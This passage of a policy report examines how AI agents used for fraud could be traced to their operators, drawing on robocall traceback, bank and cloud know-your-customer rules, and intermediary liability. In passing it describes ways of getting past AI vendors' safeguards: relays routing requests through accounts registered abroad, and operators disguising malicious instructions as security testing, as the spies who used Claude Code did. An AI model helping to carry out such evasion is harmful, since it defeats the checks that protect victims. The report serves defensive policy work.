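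There is no sign that the FCC had finalized the customer, upstream or resale proposal by early December 2026, and none of the three was on the agenda for its September meeting. The public had until July to reply to other people's comments on the customer and numbering proposals.

The FCC adopted other rules on telephone numbers in November. Internet calling companies that have or want direct access to numbers must now make new certifications about national security, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC also barred three Chinese carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from getting American numbers directly, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). These rules appear to complete a proposal from December 2025, and the limit on resale is part of a separate proposal.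 For now, a reseller can still sell its numbers to another reseller.

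## Has telephone traceback worked, and would it work for agents?

Traceback has made it much quicker to find the source of illegal calls. The evidence that it has reduced phone fraud is weaker, partly because the authorities have often been slow to act on the results. Model vendors, resellers and hosting providers could copy much of the tracing. But nobody can shut a company out of all their services at once, the way the FCC can shut a carrier out of the American telephone network.

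### How well the tracing works

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported to the FCC that it traced 5,014 calls in 2024, including a growing number of live scam calls.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected illegal robocalls traced | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Live scam calls traced | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average number of steps in a trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
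| Completed traces after which the carrier warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

Americans received about 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, including legal ones, so the group traced roughly one in 15 million. Tracing can still help at that rate because one trace can reveal the source of millions of calls.

Traceback's clearest gain has been speed. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company on a call's route, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Companies now have one working day each to respond, so a trace of about five steps should take about a week at most.

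The share of traces that reach the company that put the call on the network is harder to determine. The 69 per cent in the table covers only completed traces, and the group's letter gives no total for those. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, provides a rough minimum. It reports that the group found the first carrier had signed the call in 65 per cent of that year's traces. If that figure covers every trace, the group identified the first carrier at least 65 per cent of the time.

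Of the 714 companies the group came across in its 2024 traces, 77 repeatedly ignored it, or about one in nine. Others reply that they can't find the call in their records, which can also end a trace. When a company doesn't cooperate, the group now assigns responsibility to the company that named it, which gives carriers a reason to be careful about whose calls they accept.

Even a completed trace may do little to stop a caller. A caller who only gets a warning keeps the account, and one whose account is closed can open another elsewhere. Of the 714 companies that appeared in traces in 2024, 275 had never appeared in one before.

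### Have illegal calls fallen?

Whether telephone traceback has worked depends on the measure. The total number of robocalls, which includes appointment reminders and other legal calls, has stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. But Bercu (2025), who runs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that scam robocalls were about 50 per cent below their March 2021 peak. Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID also fell by about half between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180.

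Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fell each year from 2017 to 2024 but rose in 2025. The Independent reported that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, also found spam robocalls rising in 2025.

Losses matter more than the number of calls. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics* quotes Tom Walker, who investigated fraud for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years. Walker calculated that unwanted calls fell by 62 per cent between July 2021 and December 2023, and that reported losses from phone fraud rose by 91 per cent between December 2023 and September 2025. The two periods don't overlap, so the figures show that losses rose after calls fell, but not that both happened at the same time. One likely reason for the larger losses is that a live scammer is more persuasive than a recording, and American complaints about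 live calls have barely changed in six years.

The fall in scam robocalls can't all be credited to traceback, because carriers began signing, labelling and blocking calls in the same years. Britain uses a different strategy, yet Commsrisk found "remarkably similar" trends in complaints there. Some of the fall may therefore have causes common to both countries, such as scammers moving to other methods.

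The best evidence comes from single campaigns. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) describes one that placed over 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. When the FCC told every American carrier to act against the campaign, its calls fell by 80 per cent within 24 hours. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain any other way. But blocking stopped the calls, and tracing helps only by showing the FCC whom to block. Such gains may not last, since the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that robocallers often get around new obstacles and call volumes recover.

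### Fines that nobody collects

In 2024 the FCC imposed one fine for illegal robocalls, $6 million against Steve Kramer for the fake Biden calls. The agency reports that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any robocall fines that year. The FCC imposed three fines in 2023, and the government collected none of them.

The Justice Department has to sue for unpaid fines, but it often can't find the culprits or has more urgent cases. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases to the department, which actively pursued two. One of the nine concerned the people behind the car warranty calls. The FCC stopped most of those calls in a day, but more than a year later it still hadn't collected the fine.

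The Congressional Research Service says the Justice Department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man in 2024, but the FCC says nobody collected anything. He may have lost in court that year but not yet paid. The department also won a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls, but suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

The FTC, which brings its own lawsuits over unwanted sales calls, has done better. It says it has collected nearly $400 million since 2003, although that includes cases that did not involve traceback.

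### The critics' case

Consumer groups argue that carriers have too little reason to refuse bad traffic. *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022) explains that every company on a call's route earns a fraction of a cent when somebody answers. Carriers mostly decide whose calls to accept based on price, and a small company that gets caught can reopen under another name.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) compared the FCC's lists of uncooperative companies for 2020 and 2021 and found that 62 companies had refused at least one request in both years (*Stemming the Tide of Foreign-Originated Robocalls*, 2022). The two groups want the FCC to publish the source of each confirmed trace and the companies nearest to it, so that other carriers can refuse their calls and victims can sue. Later that year, in *In re* (2022), they proposed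 automatically suspending a high-risk company after its third trace in twelve months and requiring companies without their own equipment to post a bond, so that the FCC could collect its fines.

After two senators asked the FCC in February 2022 for more information about traces, it issued seven quarterly reports on the companies that traces led to, but it stopped after 2024. In September 2026 it proposed a public robocall scorecard for carriers. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) notes that the public can't see the underlying traceback data, and proposes to rate only companies that serve consumers directly. Kerbs objects in *The FCC Robocall Scorecard Should Grade the Whole Call Path* (2026) that this leaves out the upstream companies through which illegal calls enter the network.

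Walker used the quarterly reports to check what happened to uncooperative companies. He found 49 that had received more than five requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85 per cent of them. The FCC removed 31 of these companies from its database, after two years on average, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote to the agency in late December 2025. Chase Tech, one of the companies removed, had listed a victim of identity theft as its contact and submitted a medical article about hysterectomies instead of a plan for stopping robocalls.

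Commsrisk's *This Jurisdiction Issue Makes International Traceback Useless* argues that weak customer checks let criminals set up businesses that vanish once a trace reaches them, leaving only the carriers to punish. It doubts that stricter checks would stop a determined criminal. It adds that a call between two cooperative countries may pass through a third that refuses to help. Even carriers in friendly countries may refuse, as Germany's Deutsche Telekom did when it declined 90 American requests.

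Commsrisk also questions the Industry Traceback Group's independence. The trade association that runs it represents large carriers, and the last quarterly reports showed more illegal calls coming from the big mobile networks. Commsrisk suspects that this is why the reports stopped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### The industry's reply

Rupy, a lawyer who helped develop the traceback group, argues that enforcement works and that scammers' new methods are evidence of it. Some now use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile phone cards and place calls that appear to come from ordinary customers. These cost more than internet calling, which suggests that internet calling has become harder for scammers to use. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call based Fraud* (2025) says that a task force of the group and the big mobile carriers has already reduced such calls.

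The industry also has an argument against publishing every trace. In about 7 per cent of the traces completed in 2024, the carrier said somebody had hacked its customer's account or equipment. Other scammers pose as a legitimate phone company. Publishing names straight after a trace would expose some of these victims to blame, but that doesn't justify hiding which companies repeatedly refuse to answer.

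The authorities have also become more active since the period Walker studied. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies that had either ignored a trace or turned up in one as the point where a call entered the American network. It cut off another 14 companies in September 2026 for breaking its robocall rules, and eight more in November. State attorneys general warned 37 companies in August 2025. State AG Report's *AGs Call Out Major Providers in Ongoing Robocall Crackdown* says 19 of them then stopped appearing in traces, although some of their customers may have moved to other companies.

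Both sides therefore agree that tracing is useful when somebody acts on it quickly. They disagree mostly about whether the FCC does, and the critics have the better evidence for 2023 and 2024.

### Comparing calls with agent traffic

Traceback already covers AI agents that phone people, because their calls travel over the telephone network like any others. The comparison below is about agents that act over the internet.

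| What makes telephone traceback work | Model path | Action path |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed companies can connect | Partly: vendors approve accounts, but relays use accounts in other names | No: anyone can rent a server or use a home connection |
| Companies bill each other for calls, so each has a record of where a call came from | Mostly: vendors and resellers meter requests | No: hosts and networks mostly charge for machines and capacity |
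| One regulator covers the whole national network | No | No |
| The regulator can cut a company off from everyone | No: a vendor can close accounts only on its own service | No: a host can shut down only its own servers |
| The harm is recognisable from the call itself | Sometimes, if the vendor keeps and checks the text | Sometimes: a break-in is, a false refund claim usually isn't |

If the operator runs the model on his own machines, only the last column applies.

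Telephone carriers form a closed network. A carrier receives calls only from other carriers, so it can refuse those from unlisted companies. The lamp shop can't do the same, because its customers connect from anywhere. Model vendors are more like carriers, and could publish a list of authorised resellers and refuse to serve any others. But a relay looks to the vendor like many unrelated customers rather than a reseller, much as a SIM box looks to a mobile network like many ordinary phones. Relays are also harder to stop than SIM boxes. A SIM box has to be within range of an American mobile network, where police can seize it, while a relay can run on a rented server in almost any country.

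Model vendors usually charge by the amount of text in each request, so they and their resellers have a commercial reason to record every request. Flat-rate subscriptions weaken that reason, but vendors still have to measure use to enforce limits. However, vendors and resellers lack a shared reference number for each request. If each reseller stored the vendor's number for a request beside its own customer's account, it could identify the account behind any request the vendor asked about.

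The action path has no comparable bills, but tracing it often doesn't require them. A scammer can display a false phone number and still hold a conversation, but a program that gave a false internet address would never receive the shop's reply, so it couldn't complete the form. The address the shop sees therefore belongs to a machine that took part, and the shop can skip the intermediate networks and go straight to the host. Step-by-step tracing is necessary only when that machine was relaying traffic for another.

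A single regulator, the FCC, can require telephone carriers to answer trace requests, but no American agency can require the same of model vendors, resellers and hosts. A US law could reach much of the model path, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. It would have less effect on open-weight models, which companies in any country can host. The action path is spread over far more companies and countries. Telephone enforcement sometimes reaches hosts. The law firm FKKS notes that DigitalOcean, which rents out cloud servers, was among the 37 companies that the state attorneys general warned. But they warned it about carrying robocalls, and they would need another legal basis to act on refund fraud.

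A model vendor or host can cut off a customer in minutes by closing its account. The FCC takes much longer to cut off a carrier. According to tlp.law, it first warned Belthrough in September 2025 and removed it in March 2026, and Belthrough kept carrying suspect calls after the warning. But once the FCC removes a carrier, every other carrier must refuse its calls, whereas a customer banned by one model vendor can go to another. A blocklist shared among vendors would help, though one company's mistake could then lock an innocent customer out of every major model.

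The threat of disconnection is also believable mainly against small companies. The FCC once threatened to disconnect Twilio, a communications company worth about $10 billion, and Commsrisk argued that carrying out the threat would have been a disaster. Disconnecting AWS or OpenRouter over some of their customers would harm many honest ones.

**Recognisable harm.** The Industry Traceback Group traces a call only if it has a credible source and believes the call is fraudulent, abusive or unlawful. Such calls are fairly easy to recognise when a million people receive the same recording claiming to come from the tax office. But an agent can write a new message for each victim. Each of the 600 lamp claims looked like one an honest customer might send, and the fraud showed only in the pattern across them. The vendor could see the instruction to invent a new name and story each time, but a more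 careful operator would disguise it, as the spies who used Claude Code did when they claimed to be running security tests.

A tracing body for agents would therefore have to judge more doubtful complaints. If it accepted too many, a company could use it to unmask a critic or a competitor's research agent. The body would need staff to screen requests and a way for companies to dispute them, like the one the Industry Traceback Group already offers carriers.

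### Joining the two paths

A phone call follows one path, so each carrier only has to identify who handed it the call. The lamp shop's trace would lead to the hosting provider. If the host's customer had given his real name, investigators would not need to trace the model path. If he had used a false name, they would also want the reseller's records.

The host could help investigators find the reseller. Suppose its traffic records show that at 2.14 a.m. the server was communicating with both the shop and a reseller. An investigator could ask that reseller which account had sent requests from the server's address at that minute. This takes only times and addresses, so it could work even if the reseller had not kept the text of the requests. It would fail if the server was only relaying web traffic for a machine elsewhere, because the model requests would never pass through the server. The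 investigator would then have to ask the host which machine had connected to the server, and continue the trace from that machine.

Vendors can link the paths without the host's help by searching their logs for text that the agent read, such as the shop's claim numbers. But the investigator doesn't know which vendor to ask, so every large vendor would have to search, whereas in a telephone trace the investigator asks one company at a time.

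The records also have to last until a trace reaches them. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and a trace takes a week to reach it, the victim has only about three weeks to notice the harm and report it.

### What AI companies could copy now

American carriers traced calls voluntarily before Congress required it, and AI companies could start the same way. The large vendors, their authorised resellers and the main hosts could set up a shared portal, with a named contact at each company and a deadline of one working day. With such a portal, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

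In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, generally lets a provider give customer records, but not the text of messages, to a private body. The Act puts tighter limits on giving those records directly to the government, and other countries' privacy laws may be stricter. A voluntary traceback scheme could therefore begin by matching accounts, times and addresses, and leave it to courts and the police to obtain the text of messages.

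Vendors could also make answering trace requests a condition of resale. OpenRouter's business depends on access to their models, so vendors could threaten it with something close to disconnection without any new law. They could also adopt the traceback group's rule on uncooperative companies and treat a reseller as the source if it can't or won't say whose request it forwarded.

A new scheme could avoid the long delays and the secrecy by suspending a company automatically after a set number of ignored requests, with a right of appeal, and publishing the names of those it suspends. EPIC and NCLC have been asking the FCC for similar rules since 2022.

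Relays would have no reason to join, and the scheme would do nothing about operators who run their own models. The lamp shop could get an answer from the host the next day, without a subpoena that might take months, but the answer would still be an email address and a prepaid card.

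## Who has to know the customer, and how far up the chain?

The lamp shop's trace ends at an email address and a prepaid card because no general American law required the host or the reseller to ask for more. Laws have required banks to identify their customers for decades. Bank regulators have also had to decide how much a bank must find out about another bank's customers, and the same question arises for a model vendor that sells through resellers.

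### What banks have to do

Before an American bank opens an account, it collects the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number. It then checks these details against documents such as a passport or records such as a credit file. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and one person who runs it.

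The bank then watches the account for activity that doesn't fit what it knows about the customer. If it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it generally has 30 days to report the activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and it must not tell the customer.

These rules are in force, but on 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to the one on owners. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the rule would no longer require banks to ask a company about its owners each time it opens another account. FinCEN already exempts banks from this requirement, and the proposal would make the exemption part of the rule.

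Banks' reports help the police more than they help victims. They are confidential, so a shop that has lost money can't see them. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, far too many for investigators to read one by one.

### When one bank serves another bank's customers

A small bank in Estonia that wants to make payments in dollars usually opens an account with a larger bank in New York, an arrangement called correspondent banking. When one of the Estonian bank's customers pays a supplier in Ohio, the money moves through the Estonian bank's New York account. The New York bank is in much the same position as a model vendor that receives requests under a reseller's account.

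American law requires the New York bank to vet the Estonian bank, including its controls against money laundering, and to monitor the account. But the Treasury and the bank regulators said in a 2016 joint fact sheet that banks have no general duty to check a foreign bank's customers. The telephone rule on upstream providers likewise covers the provider that passes on the calls directly, but not that provider's customers.

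Other rules partly make up for what the New York bank doesn't know. The travel rule requires American banks to pass along the sender's name, address and account number with any payment of $3,000 or more. A foreign bank must also appoint somebody in the United States to receive subpoenas. If it defies one, the authorities can order the New York bank to close the foreign bank's account within ten business days.

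International standards go further when a foreign bank's customers can use the New York account directly. The New York bank then has to satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. This arrangement is the closest to reselling, because a reseller's customers also use the vendor's model directly. Under a similar rule, OpenRouter would have to know its customers' names but could withhold them until somebody with legal authority asked.

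The system depends on the foreign bank telling the truth. Danske Bank's Estonian branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to deceiving the American banks about those customers and its own controls, and agreed to forfeit $2 billion. A relay deceives a model vendor in much the same way, but it doesn't have a banking licence that a regulator could revoke.

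Regulators are drawing a similar line for stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value such as one dollar. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposes identity checks for issuers' customers. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that would make issuers report suspicious "primary market" transactions, those made directly with the issuer. Issuers would also need the technical means to freeze or reject forbidden transactions. An issuer might therefore have to stop someone it has never identified, much as a model vendor can block a hashed identifier without knowing whose it is.

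### How the idea reached AI

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies check the identities of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers to attack American targets, not to concerns about AI.

Egan and Heim (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from a small number of cloud companies. Egan and Heim argued that those companies were well placed to notice who was training such a model. A cloud company can also cut off a single customer, whereas export controls on chips keep hardware out of whole countries. The scheme would apply only above a set amount of computing power,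 so it would not affect most cloud customers.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues described four jobs cloud companies could do: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers say they are doing, and enforcing rules against them. They pointed out that a company can do some of this with billing data, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long, without reading the customer's files.

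Both papers are mainly about people who train powerful models. A fraudster who uses a model somebody else trained needs very little computing power, so the case for watching large customers doesn't automatically apply to him.

### The cloud customer rule

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the two concerns. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require American cloud companies to run a written customer identification programme. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already had similar checks.

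For each foreign customer, the company would have to collect a name, an address, an email address, a phone number, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with times. It would also have to identify foreign owners, using the same 25 per cent test as banks. It would have to verify all this before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used it. The programme would also have to state when the company would refuse, restrict or close an account because it couldn't establish who the customer was.

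The rule would require an American cloud company to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own customer identification programmes. Each reseller would check its customers and keep the records, so the cloud company wouldn't need to know every end customer.

The largest gap is that the rule would exempt American customers from most of its requirements. The host would have to take reasonable care to check a customer's claim to be American. Once it had verified that the customer and any owners were American, the rest of the rule, including the duty to keep records, would no longer apply. The host should therefore have the lamp fraudster's name, address and a log of his connections if he lived abroad, but if he lived in Ohio, the shop might get no more from the host than it does now.

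The proposal also fits the action path better than the model path. It covers services on which customers can run software they choose, such as rented servers. That definition probably excludes model vendors that only answer requests and resellers of those answers.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule by early December 2026. The proposal had two legal bases. Executive Order 13984 still stands, and a March notice lists it among the measures taken under the continuing emergency over foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). President Trump revoked the other, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation removed the main legal support for a further proposed duty, described in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, to report foreign customers who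 might be training large models useful for cyberattacks.

A bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer would order the Commerce Department to try again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would make cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, though its title is about training AI models. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it doesn't mention resellers.

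### Renting chips from abroad

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

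The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on 19 November. This interim final rule took effect before the public had commented. Overseas data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre has to look beyond the company that signed the contract.

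The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across data centres that work as a single system, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. A data centre that takes on a customer of this kind after the chips arrive also needs a licence at that point, and those that already had such a customer when the rule came out have 90 days to get one.

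Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would broaden the Commerce Department's powers by letting it regulate remote access as well as the movement of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The policy institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

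### Marketplaces and registered agents

The European Union already requires online marketplaces to identify the businesses that sell through them. Under Article 30 of its Digital Services Act, before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name and contact details, payment account details, any company registration number, and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check this information, for instance against free official databases, and must suspend a trader who won't correct errors. Buyers can see the trader's name and contact details. Small marketplaces are generally exempt.

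Article 30 could apply to a store where outside companies sell AI agents to European consumers, but it would require the store to identify the sellers, not the people who buy and run the agents. The rule protects customers from dishonest traders, so it would not help a trader like the lamp shop, whose customer is dishonest.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would create a federal registry of companies that supply agents to consumers. The FTC would run the registry and could remove companies that broke the rules. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* says the draft required suppliers to link each agent to its human operator's identity and covered platforms with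 more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms, in return for suppliers registering, to give their agents the same access as a human user through an interface built for agents. Suppliers would have to keep auditable records of what their agents did. The bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, or specify who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

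The lamp shop is far too small to be a covered platform. The fraudster also runs his own agent and fills in an ordinary web form, so he would have no reason to use a registered supplier. The registry would help more when a shopper's agent buys the wrong thing on a large site, because the site could find both the supplier and the shopper.

| Rule | Who must identify whom | Status in early December 2026 | Would it identify the lamp fraudster? |
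|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | Banks: customers and companies' owners | In force; changes proposed | Only if his bank or card company checked him |
| Cloud customer rule | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers: foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, not finalised | Perhaps, if he is foreign and used an American host |
| Duty to report AI training under the same proposal | US cloud companies: foreign customers training large models | Lapsed: the order behind it was revoked | No |
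| Gottheimer bill | US cloud companies: foreign customers | Proposed | Perhaps, if he is foreign |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Overseas data centres and chip exporters: large customers and their parents | In force since 19 November 2026 | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to later regulations | Proposed; passed the House | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Marketplaces: traders | In force since February 2024 | No |
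| AI AGENT Act | FTC: suppliers of agents; under the draft, suppliers: operators | Proposed; in a Senate committee | No |

### What model vendors already check

Some model vendors introduced identity checks before any law required them. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring business customers to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models. Someone at the company has to submit a government identity document from a supported country, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added a separate programme that gives verified security professionals broader access to its models for work that resembles hacking.

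Anthropic has focused more on who owns its customers. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't sell, such as China. In 2026 it also began asking some users for a photo identity document and sometimes a live selfie, for instance when they want certain features or its systems flag their account. AWS asks first-time customers of Claude to fill in a questionnaire about their company and what they plan to do with the model, but doesn't check their identity as part of it.

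These checks depend on what the customer wants to use or on how suspicious the account looks, and most users never face the strictest ones. They also apply to whoever holds the account. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, OpenRouter at first offered it only to customers who supplied their own OpenAI key. OpenAI's check then applied to the person using the model, but customers lost much of the convenience of using a reseller. Feldman reports that relays avoid such checks by forwarding requests through accounts registered abroad.

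### Three depths of duty

A law could require each company to know only its direct customers, to know every end customer, or to know only the end customers above some level of risk or volume. What the lamp shop could find out would depend on which rule the law set.

If companies must check **only their direct customers**, the host and the reseller each check the fraudster, and the model vendor checks the reseller. If the host is honest, the shop's subpoena now gets it a name and a verified address. The vendor never learns who the fraudster is, but it knows which reseller to ask. This works only if every company in the chain has the duty. If the law covered vendors but not resellers, tracing him through the model vendor would still end at an unverified account.

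A model vendor can't identify a fraudster who buys access through a relay, because the relay hides from the vendor and won't check its own customers. But if he rents a server to run the agent, the host can still identify him by checking its customers. To avoid that check, he has to find a careless host, use somebody else's machine or run the agent at home.

If the vendor has to know **every end customer**, it has to know even a fraudster who bought his access from a reseller. A reseller such as OpenRouter would have to give its customer list to each vendor, or send each customer to the vendor to be verified. Vendors compete with resellers for customers, so resellers have a commercial reason to object. Millions of people would also have to identify themselves to companies with which they have no contract.

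The duty would let a vendor recognise one person who used several resellers, but the vendor doesn't need the person's name for that. A code that stayed the same across resellers would be enough, though somebody would have to issue it. The duty achieves little against a relay, which can invent an end customer for each request as easily as it finds an account to send the request through. It would therefore weigh most on the resellers that already cooperate.

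**A rule could require identity checks only above a threshold.** Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If each of the 600 claims took four model requests of about 1,500 words each, the night's requests would cost the fraudster about $15 at $3 per million tokens. His server might cost $5 a month. Any spending threshold low enough to catch him would also catch students and hobbyists, and the threshold in the November chip rule is hundreds of AI chips above what he needs.

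Counting something closer to the harm would work better. The American INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. The lamp fraudster's 410 payouts would have passed both limits in one night, but only the shop could have counted them.

A risk-based threshold could require identification when an account starts filing the same kind of claim under hundreds of names. Somebody has to read the requests to notice this, and OpenRouter doesn't keep their text by default. The vendor may have the text, but would have to ask OpenRouter to check the customer.

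| Depth | Through an honest reseller | Through a relay | At the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct customers only | Reseller can name him | Vendor has other people's names | Host can name him |
| Every end customer | Reseller and vendor can name him | Vendor has whatever names the relay supplies | Host can name him |
| Above a volume threshold | Nobody checks him | Nobody checks him | Nobody checks him |

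In this case, it works best for each company in the chain to check its direct customers, a principle banks and telephone companies already follow. A threshold suits other dangers better. No one can train a large model for $15, and an account that asks for help breaking into networks is worth a closer look however little it spends. But a per-account limit encourages customers to split their use across many accounts, as Moonshot did.

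### Privacy and anonymous speech

A company that checks identity documents collects data worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside support firm may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. Supporters of identity checks reply that a specialist firm can inspect the document, tell the vendor that the customer passed and delete the image. That reduces the damage from a breach, but somebody still has to keep the customer's name for a trace to work.

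The proposed cloud rule would make companies protect the records from outsiders and from staff who don't need them, but would still allow any lawful disclosure. Because what counts as lawful can change, people who agree to a check meant to catch fraudsters can't be sure what later governments will use it for. For example, FinCEN's November proposal confirms that banks may ask companies' owners about their immigration status where other risks justify it, and would stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale warns that Congress, states or a future administration may examine whether banks passed on information to help immigration enforcement.

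Users also tell AI models about illnesses, marriages and political opinions, and may ask fewer questions if their names are attached to the conversations. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. Courts have not settled how far either ruling applies to AI models.

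The best reply is to check people's identities when they want to do things that affect others, not when they only want to talk to a chatbot. Renting a server or placing thousands of phone calls reveals less about a person's thoughts than a year of conversations with a chatbot. This also favours putting the duty on hosts and agent platforms ahead of model vendors. The distinction is imperfect, since journalists and dissidents rent servers too, and a host that knows their names can give those names to a hostile government.

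### Small firms and forged documents

Checks have fixed costs, which weigh more on a small reseller than on AWS. Model vendors facing large fines might also drop small resellers rather than investigate them, leaving the trade to a few large resellers and to relays. Correspondent banks have a similar incentive, because dropping a small foreign bank can be cheaper than investigating it. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and that they withdrew most from countries with weak controls on illicit finance.

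To limit the cost, the proposed cloud rule adjusts the programme to a company's size and lets a company that only resells adopt its supplier's programme. Article 30's exemption for small marketplaces is simpler, but if small hosts had a similar exemption, fraudsters would know to use them. Sharing a programme is therefore better, although a small reseller would depend on its supplier for one more service.

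Forged documents are harder to deal with. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake was selling images of false identity documents for $15 each, and that 404 Media had used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Vendors can defeat a simple image by asking for a live selfie or reading the chip in a passport. Neither method helps if a real person passes the check and then sells the account. Banks handle this by monitoring accounts after opening them, and the proposed cloud rule would also require companies to recheck customers periodically.

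An identity check that some people can cheat may still make it more expensive to return after a ban. The $15 that OnlyFake charges for a false passport would not deter a man who makes $14,000 in a night, but it could matter a great deal to a relay. If every account needed its own identity, as OpenAI's limit on reusing documents roughly requires, a relay with 20,000 accounts would have to spend $300,000 on false passports, and pay again for each account that the vendor closed.

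## When is a company in the middle liable for what passes through it?

The lamp shop may learn the fraudster's name and still recover nothing, because he has spent the $14,000 or lives beyond the reach of an American court. It will then consider suing the companies he used. The host, the reseller and the model vendor all have money, and each supplied something he needed. If one of them had to pay, its liability would be secondary, meaning legal responsibility for a wrong someone else committed.

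In American law, a company's liability for what passes through it depends on the kind of company and the kind of wrong. A phone company, a website that carries a libel and an internet provider whose customers copy music each fall under a different rule. The European Union has one set of exemptions from liability for nearly every kind of illegal content.

### Companies that must serve everybody

A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, has to serve anyone who pays, on reasonable terms. Because it can't turn customers away, the law rarely holds it responsible for what they send. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a customer used the company's equipment to play callers a recording that defamed a bishop. The bishop complained to the company, but New York's highest court held that the company hadn't published the recording and wasn't liable.

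A carrier is still responsible for its own conduct and for breaching specific duties, such as those in the FCC's robocall rules. Lingo's settlement, for example, was over the false signatures it put on the fake Biden calls, not the calls' content.

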